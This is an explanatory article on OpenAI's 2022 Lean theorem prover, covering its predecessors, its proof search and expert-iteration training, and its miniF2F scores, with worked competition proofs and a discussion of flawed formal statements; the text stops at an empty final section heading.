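# OpenAI's 2022 Lean theorem prover and formal olympiad problems

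## Formal proof and OpenAI's first provers, 2020 to 2021

In February 2022 the AI company OpenAI published a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. A language model proposed the steps of a proof, the proof checker Lean tested them, and the researchers retrained the model on the proofs that passed (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022, *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*). The prover solved some problems from American school competitions and two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school students. Three papers from 2020 and 2021 had supplied its search method, much of its training data and the test OpenAI used to evaluate it.

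### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a proof assistant. A user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and OpenAI's work used Lean 3.

Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks each proof as a proof term, which is a single expression in Lean's underlying logic. Proof terms are hard for people to write. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), the blog post that accompanied the paper, compares them to assembly code. Users therefore write tactics, which are commands that build the term. A tactic either proves the current goal, which is the statement still to be proved, or replaces it with simpler goals. Some tactics take one small step, while others run a long search. The kernel checks the finished term whichever tactics built it,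 so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is also faulty.

After each tactic, Lean displays the tactic state, which lists the goals still open and the hypotheses available for proving each one. A three-line proof in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) shows how the state changes. It proves that if two integers *a* and *b* are different, then *a* − *b* is not zero.

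| Tactic | Hypotheses afterwards | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (before the first tactic) | none | for all integers *a*, *b*: if *a* ≠ *b* then *a* − *b* ≠ 0 |
| `intros a b h hab` | `h`: *a* ≠ *b*; `hab`: *a* − *b* = 0 | false |
| `apply h` | the same | *a* = *b* |
| `apply int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab` | | none: the proof is complete |

Lean defines "*x* ≠ *y*" as "*x* = *y* implies false", so to prove that *a* − *b* is not zero, one assumes that it is zero and derives a contradiction. The first tactic names the two assumptions, `h` (*a* ≠ *b*) and `hab` (*a* − *b* = 0), and leaves "false" as the goal. Since `h` means that *a* = *b* implies false, applying it changes the goal from "false" to *a* = *b*. The last tactic proves this from `hab`, using a library lemma that two integers are equal if their difference is zero.

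Mathlib is the main community library of formalised mathematics for Lean. In 2021, Han and colleagues counted 140 contributors and almost 500,000 lines, with more than 46,000 lemmas and 21,000 definitions.

### A game with unlimited moves and no opponent

Polu and Sutskever began OpenAI's work on formal proof with *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). They explained the choice of formal proof by comparing it with the board game Go. In both, a computer can tell without human help whether an attempt succeeded, so a program can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already used this approach to master Go and chess by playing against itself.

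Polu and colleagues described in 2022 two ways in which proving theorems differs from playing Go. One is that a prover has no finite list of moves, because a tactic can take any mathematical expression as its argument, including one that appears nowhere in the goal. A Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone. Polu and Sutskever give a small example, the proof that 3 + 2 = 5. The natural first step is transitivity: if *A* = *B* and *B* = *C*, then *A* = *C*. Here *A* is 3 + 2 and *C* is 5, but the prover has to supply *B*. The library proof uses 4 + 1, which leaves the goals 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, the second of which is the definition of 5. Hard problems require many choices like this, such as a number that witnesses an existence claim or an intermediate lemma worth proving first.

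The other difference is that a prover has no opponent. When a program plays itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so the difficulty rises as the program improves. A prover works on a fixed set of statements. If they are too hard, it proves none, gets no new data and does not improve. It also has no obvious way to produce easier versions to practise on.

OpenAI handled the unlimited choice of proof steps by generating them with a language model, an approach it developed in 2020 and 2021. It did not address the lack of an opponent to train against until its 2022 paper.

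### GPT-f and Metamath

Polu and Sutskever first built their prover, GPT-f, for Metamath, a much simpler system than Lean. Every proof step in Metamath takes a theorem already proved and substitutes expressions for its variables. A Metamath checker fits in a few hundred lines of code, which made experiments quick. Metamath's main library held about 38,000 proofs, which yielded about three million training examples, each pairing a goal with the step a human had taken.

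The largest version in regular use had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). To prove a theorem, GPT-f put it at the root of a tree and sampled 32 candidate steps from the model. The checker threw out the invalid ones, and each valid step added its new goals to a queue. The program then took the most promising goal from the queue and repeated the process, up to 128 times. At first "most promising" meant most probable. Each goal carried the sum of the log-probabilities that the model had given to the steps leading to it,

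score(*g*) = log *p*(step 1) + log *p*(step 2) + … ,

and the highest score went first. Since every further step lowers the sum, this rule favours shallow goals and tends to explore widely before it goes deep.

A second training task corrected for that. The researchers took many goals from past searches, labelled each as proved or not, and trained the same model to predict the label. If *f*(*g*) is the predicted probability that goal *g* can be proved, the value of *g* is the product of *f* over *g* and all the other goals that the same step produced. The value is a product because a step that produces three goals is useless unless all three can be proved. The researchers twice ran searches and then retrained the model on the proofs and labelled goals, an early form of the loop that the 2022 paper calls expert iteration.

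GPT-f proved 56.22% of about a thousand held-out Metamath theorems, against 21.16% for MetaGen-IL, the best earlier system. Part of the gap came from model size. MetaGen-IL had only around 300,000 parameters, and a GPT-f model with 160 million parameters reached 29% without prior training on other text. On the validation theorems, first training the 774-million-parameter model on web text, computer code and mathematical writing raised its score from 31.58% to 42.56%, and two rounds of the cycle raised it to 47.21%. Most of the remaining rise came from searching more, with up to 32 attempts per theorem instead of the four used in the earlier comparisons, so the 56.22% reflects a large amount of computation as well as the model.

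GPT-f also found shorter proofs of theorems already in Metamath's library, and the maintainers accepted 23 of them. As far as Polu and Sutskever could tell, no deep learning system had contributed to a formal library before.

But Metamath lacks powerful tactics, which makes even arithmetic laborious. Adding two nine-digit numbers took 48 proof steps on average, where other systems generally need one, and each extra step is another chance for the search to go wrong.

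### The move to Lean

Lean had tactics but little training data. Han and colleagues could extract only about 128,000 human-written tactic steps from Lean and mathlib, and a large model began to memorise them almost immediately. To get more data, they developed proof artifact co-training (PACT), which used the proof terms that Lean stores for every tactic proof.

The stored term for the small theorem about *a* − *b*, for example, is a nested expression. If its innermost part, which proves *a* = *b*, is removed, Lean reports what belongs in the hole and which hypotheses are available there. That report matches the tactic state after the second line of the table above. Any part of any stored term can be removed in this way, so one short proof yields dozens of exercises. Han and colleagues turned these into nine kinds of task, including predicting the next lemma, filling in the missing piece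 of a proof, picking out the hypotheses that a step uses and guessing the theorem's name. The tasks produced about 21 million examples in total, and the model trained on them alongside the human tactic steps.

With the extra tasks, the model's success rate on 3,071 held-out mathlib theorems rose from 32.2% to 48.4%. An existing Lean search routine that works through a fixed list of tactics proved 9.9%. The gain looks real, since a standard technique for curbing memorisation, used without the extra tasks, reached only 33.6%. The researchers also searched the model's earlier training text for the test theorems, and excluding every theorem that might have leaked lowered the success rate by only one percentage point. A stricter test used 2,807 theorems added to mathlib after the data was collected, often about newly defined concepts. The model proved 37.1% of them, though some were easy, since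 the one-word tactic `refl` proved 11.6% of the set.

Han and colleagues acknowledged that although PACT gets more out of a fixed library, a prover that keeps improving will exhaust any fixed set of theorems and then need new ones. A prover has no opponent to supply new problems, as a game-playing program does in self-play.

### The IMO Grand Challenge and miniF2F

Library theorems are an awkward measure of mathematical ability. Many are bookkeeping lemmas peculiar to one system, and a score on Metamath's library can't be compared with a score on Lean's. Competition problems were an obvious alternative. In 2019 a group that included Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had already proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that can win a gold medal at the IMO.

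Under the proposed rules, the AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and return a formal proof that Lean's kernel could check within ten minutes. It would have the same time as human contestants, four and a half hours for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power but no access to the internet. Unlike human contestants, it could not earn partial credit. The developers had to release the system as open source before the contest began. Selsam's group left out a version in ordinary language, partly because Selsam thought it hopelessly hard. In a forum exchange between Rute and Buzzard (2023), Jason Rute recalled that Selsam had promised to resign if it happened. Even the formal version seemed far off. In Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (September 2020), de Moura said that if Lean entered that year's contest,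 "we'd probably get a zero".

Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, built a stepping stone towards the challenge, and the "F2F" in the name stands for its formal-to-formal format. The benchmark has 488 statements, split at random into 244 for validation and 244 for testing, with the same mix of problem types in each half:

| Source | Statements in each half |
|---|---|
| IMO | 20 |
| AIME, a selective American competition | 15 |
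| AMC, the American competitions below it | 45 |
| MATH, a collection of competition-style exercises in five levels of difficulty | 130 |
| Other school and undergraduate exercises | 34 |

More than half of the statements in miniF2F are exercises from the MATH dataset, and about one in twelve comes from the IMO. Geometry and combinatorics are scarce because most formal libraries handled them poorly.

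People wrote all the formal statements by hand, at about fifteen minutes each. One multiple-choice question from the 2000 AMC gives two non-zero real numbers that satisfy *ab* = *a* − *b*, and students must choose a possible value of *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* − *ab* from five options. Because Lean proves propositions rather than answering questions, the formal version states the two hypotheses, and the goal is to prove that the expression equals 2, the correct choice. The proof takes three tactics, which clear the fractions, substitute *a* − *b* for *ab*, and check the remaining algebra.

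For "find the value" and "find all numbers such that" questions, the formal statement also includes the answer. The prover only has to show that the answer is right and, where necessary, that there is no other. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that this is sometimes much easier, and expected it to complicate fair comparison with human contestants. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, noted that all five of that year's non-geometry problems asked for something to be determined. Translating problems by hand also introduces errors. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, later found that the formal and ordinary wording did not match in more than half of miniF2F's problems.

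Scores on miniF2F are reported as pass@*k*, the share of statements proved when each gets *k* separate proof searches. Because the model samples its steps at random, a search that fails once may succeed when repeated. Suppose a prover runs eight searches on each of ten statements. It proves two of them every time, another two in just one search out of eight, and the other six never. Its pass@8 is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Its pass@1, the average success rate of a single search, is (2 × 1 + 2 × ⅛) ÷ 10, or 22.5%. The same prover can score differently at different values of *k*, so pass rates are comparable only when *k* is the same and the searches are of similar size.

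The first results on the test half were these:

| Prover | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-f in Metamath | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed list of tactics in Lean, no neural network | 18.0% | not applicable |
| GPT-f in Lean, trained with PACT | 24.6% | 29.2% |

The same method's success rate was nearly twenty times higher in Lean than in Metamath. A script that tried 17 tactics in a fixed order (the middle row) proved 44 of the 244 statements, which suggests that much of the advantage came from Lean's tactics. With a single search per statement, the language model proved about 16 more.

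GPT-f added the ability to guide those tactics. One test statement says that if *a*² + *b*² = 2, then *ab* ≤ 1. Lean's tactic for nonlinear inequalities, `nlinarith`, fails to prove this on its own. GPT-f called the same tactic with a hint, the fact that (*a* − *b*)² is never negative. Expanding the square gives 2*ab* ≤ *a*² + *b*² = 2, so *ab* ≤ 1. The expression (*a* − *b*)² does not appear in the goal, so the model had to produce it, as it had to produce 4 + 1 in the Metamath example.

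Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-f with GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020. GPT-3 answered 6.0% of MATH's algebra questions in ordinary language, while GPT-f in Lean proved 51.4% of the algebra statements taken from the same collection. They presented this as a rough measure of how much a formal system helps, but the comparison favors GPT-f because the statements it was given included the answers, which GPT-3 had to find. GPT-f's proofs on the test half were very short, averaging 2.5 tactics, and it rarely proved problems that needed more than two non-trivial steps of reasoning.

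## How the 2022 prover searched and learned

A theorem prover has no opponent to play against, so Polu and colleagues gave theirs a set of formal statements of varied difficulty. It would prove the easy statements first, learn from those proofs, and then prove slightly harder ones. Nobody has to write proofs for the statements, so they take much less work to produce than ordinary training data.

### The model and its link to Lean

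The model is a transformer, the same general design as GPT-3, with 36 layers and 774 million parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then 72 billion tokens of mathematics and code. Python code, mathematics papers and the question site Math StackExchange each made up a quarter of the second batch. The Python collection was about 90 times larger than the StackExchange one, so equal shares gave each page of StackExchange far more weight than each page of Python. Another 17% came from the exercises that Han and colleagues had extracted from Lean's stored proof terms, and the rest from smaller mathematics sites.

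Han and colleagues had programmed their proof search inside Lean, which made it hard to change and to run on many machines. For the 2022 system, OpenAI wrote *lean-gym*, a small program that lets outside software, such as a Python script, operate Lean through three text commands. `init_search` takes the name of a theorem and returns its first tactic state with an identifying number. `run_tac` takes the number of a state and a tactic, and returns either the new state or an error. `clear_search` deletes a search. Since every state keeps its number, the search program can return to any earlier state and try another tactic.

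The documentation for *lean-gym* includes a complete proof that if a prime number *p* divides the product of two integers *m* and *n*, then *p* divides the absolute value of one of them:

| State | Tactic run on it | Goal in the new state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `intros` | *p* divides abs(*m*) or *p* divides abs(*n*) |
| 1 | `apply (nat.prime.dvd_mul hp).mp` | *p* divides abs(*m*) × abs(*n*) |
| 2 | `rw ← int.nat_abs_mul` | *p* divides abs(*m* × *n*) |
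| 3 | `exact int.coe_nat_dvd_left.mp h` | no goals |

The second tactic uses the library's version of the theorem for natural numbers, that a prime dividing a product divides one of the factors. The third combines the two absolute values into one, and the last uses the hypothesis `h`, that *p* divides *mn*, to finish the proof.

When no goals are left, lean-gym checks that the proof matches the original statement. It also rejects any proof that relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The prover trains on proofs it has found, and `sorry` closes any goal, so without this check the training data would soon fill up with proofs that consist only of `sorry`.

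### Two training tasks

The model learned two tasks, both as text prediction. In the first, it receives the theorem's name and the current tactic state, and predicts the next tactic. The name is a hint about where the theorem sits in mathlib, and therefore which definitions, notation and earlier results are available. The tactic state doesn't include this information, and a tactic that uses an unavailable theorem fails.

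In the second task, the model receives the same name and state but predicts how many tactics a proof will need. The answer is one of 11 buckets:

- Bucket 0 is for states with no known proof, which count as infinitely far from one.
- Bucket 1 is for proofs of more than 20 tactics.
- Buckets 2 to 10 divide up the proofs of 20 tactics or fewer, with the shortest in bucket 10.

The model's output is a probability for each bucket, and the search program turns these into a single value for the state *g*:

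*v*(*g*) = (0 × *p*₀ + 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + … + 10 × *p*₁₀) ÷ 10

The formula in the paper divides by the number of buckets, 11, but Polu and colleagues appear to have meant 10. They wrote that a state certain to belong in bucket 10 has value 1, and dividing by 11 gives 10/11. The error doesn't affect the search, because changing the divisor scales every value equally and leaves the ranking the same. The 2022 preprint also describes the weights as logits, which are raw scores. Polu and colleagues corrected this to probabilities in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2023.

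Suppose the search has reached two states. For state A the model gives a probability of 0.2 to bucket 0, 0.3 to bucket 8 and 0.5 to bucket 10. For state B it gives 0.05 to bucket 0 and 0.95 to bucket 3. Their values are

*v*(A) = (0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 10) ÷ 10 = 0.74

*v*(B) = (0.95 × 3) ÷ 10 = 0.285

so the program works on A first. The 2020 version of GPT-f predicted only whether a goal could be proved, and on that measure B would come first, at 95% against 80%. The new value favours A because its proof, if there is one, is probably short.

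### One proof search

The search is the one Polu and Sutskever used for Metamath, except that it orders states by the new value and samples eight tactics per expansion instead of 32. Each expansion takes the highest-valued state from the queue, runs the sampled tactics in Lean, skipping repeats, and adds the resulting states to the queue.

Suppose three of the first eight tactics work and lead to states with values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The program expands the 0.7 state next. If the best resulting state has a value of only 0.3, the program goes back to the 0.4 state and tries eight tactics there. It can still return to the 0.3 state later if the alternatives turn out worse.

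The search ends when some state has no goals left, or after 512 expansions. Each expansion tries up to eight tactics, so a search tries at most 4,096. The four-line proof about primes would take at least four expansions, one for each tactic. Han and colleagues had sampled 16 tactics per expansion. OpenAI tested the effect of halving this number with an early version of the model on mathlib's validation theorems, which it used to check progress. The success rate fell from 48.5% to 46.7% with one search per theorem, but only from 57.6% to 57.5% with eight searches. Sampling eight tactics was therefore a sensible way to save computation in a system that would run a great many searches.

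### The training loop

The full procedure has six steps, the last three of which repeat:

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on human-written tactics from mathlib and on some of the proof-term exercises. The result is the base model, which can predict tactics but not proof sizes.
2. Use the base model to run one search on each of about 25,000 mathlib training statements. There are no values yet, so this search ranks states by the probability of the tactics that led to them.
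3. From the successful searches, collect the tactics used in the proofs and a proof size for each state visited. Fine-tune the base model on these and the human-written tactics, in a single pass. The result is the starting model.
4. Use the latest model to search for proofs of all the statements in the curriculum.
5. Keep the successful searches, pool them with those from earlier rounds of the loop, and remove duplicates.
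6. Fine-tune the base model again, in a single pass, on the pooled data and the human-written tactics. Go back to step 4 with the new model.

OpenAI ran the loop for eight rounds. In each round, it trained a new model from the base model, using proofs found in earlier rounds, instead of continuing to train the previous model. Making a single pass over the data also limited memorisation. In 2020, Polu and Sutskever had found that a model that fitted its training proofs too closely did badly in repeated rounds, probably because it became overconfident and explored too little. Polu and colleagues still accepted a little overfitting on the human-written tactics, which the base model had already seen once, because repeating them improved the results overall. By the end of a run on mathlib alone, more than 90% of the training data came from the prover's own searches.

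OpenAI's researchers found that removing duplicates across all rounds, not just within each one, was important for keeping the loop stable. An easy theorem may yield the same proof every time, so without this step the few tactics in that proof would take up more of the data with each round. Pooling the searches instead builds one large tree for each statement, containing every distinct step found so far. If several searches have proved the same state, the tree keeps the smallest proof size.

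The tree also contains states that no search has proved, because a successful search usually visits many states outside the final proof and leaves some of them open. These open states go into the training data with an infinite proof size, in bucket 0. Without them, the model would see only states that have proofs and could not learn to give dead ends a low value. Some of the labels are wrong, since a state may be open only because the search ended before finding its proof. Pooling can correct such an error, because a state stops being a negative example once a later search proves it. Failed searches stay out of the data because they contain only negative examples.

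The starting model proved 56.3% of mathlib's validation theorems with a single search each, compared with 46.7% for the base model. Only a small part of this gain came from predicting proof size. When OpenAI trained the same model to predict success or failure instead, as in 2020, it still proved 55.6%. With eight searches per theorem, the model that predicted proof size proved 66.3%, and the one that predicted success or failure proved 65.9%. The rest of the gain came from having a learned value at all and from training on newly found proofs. The 2022 figures do not separate these two effects, but a Metamath experiment by Polu and Sutskever did. Over two rounds, their model gained only about 0.6 percentage points from retraining on new proofs alone, and 4.65 points when it also used a learned value.

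### Where expert iteration came from

Polu and colleagues called their loop expert iteration and credited the idea to the AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). But the name comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which Polu and Sutskever had cited for it in 2020. Silver and colleagues also cited that work, but used the term "policy iteration".

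Anthony and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had independently developed a version of the method for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. Their paper first appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before DeepMind's paper was published.

Anthony and colleagues applied the method to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A slow tree search, the "expert", finds good moves, and a fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds better moves. In OpenAI's prover, the expert is the proof search with Lean as its checker, and the apprentice is the language model. Unlike a Hex search, which recommends a move in any position, a proof search that fails produces no training data.

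### The three sets of statements

The largest set was the roughly 25,000 training statements from mathlib. These already had human proofs, but the prover often found different ones.

For the second set, OpenAI wrote a program that generates inequalities. It starts with between two and eight positive variables and four whole numbers, and combines them with operations such as addition, square roots and logarithms, keeping track of which expressions must be positive. It puts the results into well-known inequalities, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality or the fact that a square is never negative. It then builds these up into larger inequalities, for example by adding two together. Finally, Lean's own simplifier tidies the result. One of the simplest examples is

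2*a*(*a* − 68) ≤ (*a* − 68)² + *a*²

which is the fact that (*x* − *y*)² is never negative, with *x* = *a* and *y* = *a* − 68. Every statement is true by construction, but the prover has to work out how to take it apart.

Two settings control how hard the statements are to prove. One, from 0 to 7, is the number of operations used to build the starting expressions, and the other, from 0 to 6, is the number of times the program builds on the inequality. The second had much more effect on difficulty. OpenAI generated 100 statements for each of the 56 combinations, or 5,600 in all, without proofs. To give the model a start, the researchers added a separate set of 100 easy inequalities, with proofs, to its training data.

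The third set was closest to miniF2F, the competition benchmark OpenAI wanted to improve on. It contained 327 exercises translated into Lean by hand. 302 came from the two volumes of *The Art of Problem Solving*, textbooks for school students preparing for American competitions. The other 25 came from the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset. OpenAI took these from MATH's training problems, while miniF2F's MATH problems come only from the test set. OpenAI also checked that none of the 327 exercises appeared in miniF2F. If each took about fifteen minutes to translate, as miniF2F problems usually do, the whole set would have taken around 80 hours.

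| Statements | Number | Searches for each, per round | Total searches per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | about 25,000 | 1 | about 25,000 |
| Generated inequalities | 5,600 | 1 | 5,600 |
| Textbook and contest exercises | 327 | 8 | 2,616 |
| All three | about 30,900 | | about 33,200 |

The exercises made up about 1% of the statements but received about 8% of the searches.

### The cost of a run

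Training on all three sets took about 2,000 A100-days, equivalent to running 200 Nvidia A100 data-centre chips for ten days. A single search took about six minutes on one A100 on average.

Polu and colleagues did not report how much of the total compute went to searching and how much to training, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Eight rounds of 33,200 searches at 0.1 A100-hours each come to about 26,600 A100-hours, or 1,100 A100-days, which is about 55% of the total. The estimate is rough because the 0.1 figure is rounded. The share would be 44% at 0.08 A100-hours per search and 66% at 0.12.

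The computation needed for searching also influenced the choice of model size. In brief trials, larger models proved more statements with a single search, but each search took more computation. With the same total computation, a smaller model running more searches often proved more statements, and OpenAI judged 774 million parameters a good compromise for its computing budget.

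## What the prover solved and what the scores mean

### Retraining compared with more searching

Polu and colleagues first ran the loop on mathlib's training statements alone. Over eight rounds, the prover's success rate on the library's validation theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6% with one search per theorem. The number of training statements it proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476, and the average length of its proofs of them fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0.

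The model had already trained on human proofs of all those statements. Polu and colleagues thought it still improved because it found different proofs, and because each round let it prove slightly harder statements. For example, one library lemma is that inverting every number in a finite collection and then multiplying gives the inverse of the product. The human proof deals separately with the case where one of the numbers is zero. The prover used induction on the size of the collection, which made the proof much shorter.

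Running more searches also proves more theorems, even if the model learns nothing. To separate the effect of retraining from that of extra searching, Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that skipped the retraining and kept searching with the starting model. They estimated how this loop would have done if it had spent the first loop's training computation on more searches. Retraining did much better for the same computation, though the comparison relies on extrapolating the search-only results.

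The generated inequalities gave a clearer test because OpenAI controlled their difficulty. There were 800 at each of seven depths, and the human-written proofs given to the model covered only the second-shallowest. The loop eventually proved 6 of the 800 deepest inequalities, which is less than 1% but far deeper than any it was given proofs for. Search alone proved none of them, though it had only about eight tries at each statement and might have proved a few with many more.

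OpenAI then added the 327 textbook and contest exercises. The prover solved 100 of them, and Polu and colleagues suspected that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

### The miniF2F scores

The table compares the 2021 Lean prover, the 2022 system before the loop (the starting model), and the 2022 system after eight rounds of the loop on all three sets of statements (the full-curriculum model).

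| Prover | Half of miniF2F | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Lean prover | validation | 23.9% | 29.3% | not reported |
| Starting model | validation | 28.5% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| Full-curriculum model | validation | 33.6% | 41.2% | 47.3% |
| 2021 Lean prover | test | 24.6% | 29.2% | not reported |
| Starting model | test | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| Full-curriculum model | test | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

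OpenAI announced "a new state-of-the-art (41.2% vs 29.3%)". Those are pass@8 scores on the validation half. On the test half, the scores are 34.5% and 29.2%, a gain of about 13 problems, compared with 29 on the validation half.

The loop accounts for only about half of the validation gain. Polu and colleagues also tested the base model, which predicts tactics but not proof sizes, and their results allow a breakdown:

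| Change | pass@8 on validation afterwards | Extra problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 Lean prover | 29.3% | |
| New pre-training and a newer copy of mathlib | 31.8% | 6 |
| Larger searches | 33.6% | 4 |
| Proof-size estimates and a first round of found proofs | 35.5% | 5 |
| Eight rounds of the loop | 41.2% | 14 |

Depending on the number of searches, the full-curriculum model proved 12 to 15 more problems than the starting model on the validation half and 7 to 9 more on the test half. This improved the score about as much as running eight times as many searches. With 8 searches per statement, the full-curriculum model matched the starting model's score with 64 on the validation half and slightly beat it on the test half.

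Much of this gain came from mathlib. A model trained in the loop on mathlib alone reached 33.0% on the test half with eight searches. Adding the inequalities and exercises raised that by only 1.5 percentage points, or about four problems, and made each round about a third larger.

Polu and colleagues did not explain why the test half improved less. The 2021 prover had done about equally well on both halves, so the test problems were probably not much harder. One possible reason for the gap is that the researchers followed the validation score from round to round, and choices made while watching a score tend to favour it. The test scores are therefore the better guide to how well the prover could solve new problems.

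### Two of the competition proofs

Across both halves of miniF2F, the 2022 models solved 26 problems from the AMC 12 (the AMC paper for the oldest students), 6 from the AIME and 2 adapted from the IMO. The benchmark has 90 AMC, 30 AIME and 40 IMO problems in total. The starting model could already solve 26 of these 34 solved problems. Only the full-curriculum model solved the two IMO problems and two of the AIME problems.

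One AMC problem from 2020 asks what kind of number

((*n* + 2)! − (*n* + 1)!) ÷ *n*!

always is when *n* is at least 9. The correct option is a perfect square, and the formal statement supplies this answer. The prover has to show that some natural number *x* has a square equal to the expression. Its main step is the tactic `use n + 1`, which proposes *x* = *n* + 1. Because (*n* + 2)! is (*n* + 2)(*n* + 1)*n*! and (*n* + 1)! is (*n* + 1)*n*!, dividing by *n*! leaves

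(*n* + 2)(*n* + 1) − (*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)²

and two simplification tactics check the algebra. OpenAI highlighted `n + 1` as a term that the model had generated itself. It was not a difficult guess, since *n* + 1 already appears in the statement inside a factorial, but the simplification tactics could not have finished the proof without it.

The second problem of the 1964 IMO asks for a proof that if *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of a triangle, then

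*a*²(*b* + *c* − *a*) + *b*²(*c* + *a* − *b*) + *c*²(*a* + *b* − *c*) ≤ 3*abc*

The prover's whole proof is one call to `nlinarith`, with the hints that (*b* − *a*)², (*c* − *b*)², (*a* − *c*)² and (*c* − *a*)² are never negative. The last two are the same square, so either can go. `nlinarith` multiplies pairs of known facts together and looks for a combination of the products that proves the goal. Here a suitable combination comes from the identity

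2 × (right side − left side) = (*b* + *c* − *a*)(*b* − *c*)² + (*c* + *a* − *b*)(*c* − *a*)² + (*a* + *b* − *c*)(*a* − *b*)²

In a triangle, the sum of any two sides is greater than the third, so the first factor in each product is positive. The squares cannot be negative, so the sum of the products cannot be negative either, and the inequality follows. For a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the inequality becomes 168 ≤ 180. Twice the difference is 24, which is the sum of the three products, 6, 16 and 2.

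A person solving this problem would have to find the identity or something like it, but the prover only had to find the squares because `nlinarith` computed how to combine them.

### How much the tactics did

Lean's tactics clearly account for much of the prover's success. On the test half, a fixed list of tactics with no language model proved 44 statements, while the full-curriculum model proved about 89 with 64 searches per statement. Polu and colleagues acknowledged that many problems that are laborious for people are trivial in Lean because of its tactics. For example, one exercise asks for the sum of the last digits of the multiples of 3 between 0 and 50. The one-word tactic `refl` proves that the answer is 78, because Lean can compute the sum.

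OpenAI's researchers argued that the model's contribution was to supply expressions that appear nowhere in the tactic state. Zheng and colleagues had found that `nlinarith` can fail without the right hints. The 1964 problem is weak evidence of this skill, though, because squares of differences are the first hints most people would try for an inequality in three variables. A short script that always tried them would have found the same proof.

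A 1990 AIME problem is better evidence. It gives the values of *ax* + *by*, *ax*² + *by*², *ax*³ + *by*³ and *ax*⁴ + *by*⁴, and the solver must find *ax*⁵ + *by*⁵. After some rearranging, the model gave `nlinarith` four squares as hints. Two of them, (*x* − *y*)² and (*x* + *y* − 2)², were necessary, and the second is hard to guess from the problem. The other two did nothing, which suggests that the model was partly guessing.

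In another exercise, 24*x*² − 19*x* − 35 equals (*Ax* − 5)(2*Bx* + *C*) for every *x*, and the goal is to find *AB* − 3*C*. The model substituted *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which gave `nlinarith` enough equations to finish the proof. Any three different values would have worked, but substituting numbers at all was a useful idea that the goal did not suggest.

### Weak and mistaken statements

The other IMO problem, the first from 1961, is much easier in its formal version. Contestants had to solve the equations

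*x* + *y* + *z* = *a*,  *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = *b*²,  *xy* = *z*²

and find the conditions on *a* and *b* under which *x*, *y* and *z* are different positive numbers. The formal statement assumes that they are different and positive, gives the conditions (*a* > 0 and *b*² < *a*² < 3*b*²), and asks only for a proof that the conditions follow. Nobody has to solve the equations.

The conditions follow without the third equation. The sum of three positive numbers is positive, so *a* > 0. Expanding the squares gives *a*² − *b*² = 2(*xy* + *yz* + *zx*), which is also positive. It also gives 3*b*² − *a*² = (*x* − *y*)² + (*y* − *z*)² + (*z* − *x*)², which is positive because the numbers differ.

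Polu and colleagues stated in a footnote that their formal version of the 1961 problem was much weaker than the original, and OpenAI's announcement described both IMO problems as "adapted". Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov (2024), in *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*, called both simplified. That is fair for the 1961 problem, but the formal statement of the 1964 problem has the same assumptions and conclusion as the original, so the prover solved one IMO problem at full strength.

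A mistake also spoiled one of the examples in OpenAI's announcement. The exercise, from the training set, defines *f*(*x*) = *Ax* + *B* and *g*(*x*) = *Bx* + *A*, with *A* and *B* different. The task is to find *A* + *B*, given that *f*(*g*(*x*)) − *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *B* − *A*. Expanding the left side gives *A*² − *B*² + *B* − *A*, so *A*² = *B*². Since *A* and *B* differ, *A* = −*B* and the answer is 0.

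On the day of the announcement, Bailey (2022) pointed out in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, that the formal version had *f* where it should have had *g*, so *f*(*x*) had to equal both *Ax* + *B* and *Bx* + *A*. At *x* = 0 this makes *A* equal to *B*, which contradicts the assumption that they differ, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. The model's proof used this contradiction by choosing *x* = 0.

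Polu replied that student contractors had written the formal statements and that the typo made the problem trivial. He added a footnote to the announcement that night. The mistake did not affect the benchmark scores, because the exercise was not in miniF2F. But OpenAI had used the exercise to show that the prover could chain several non-trivial steps, and the exercise no longer supported that claim.

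Polu also explained in the thread that when the prover is said to have solved a hard problem, it may have found a proof only once in all of training, with no guarantee of finding one again in a later round. Running the latest model many times would usually recover a proof.

### What later audits imply for the scores

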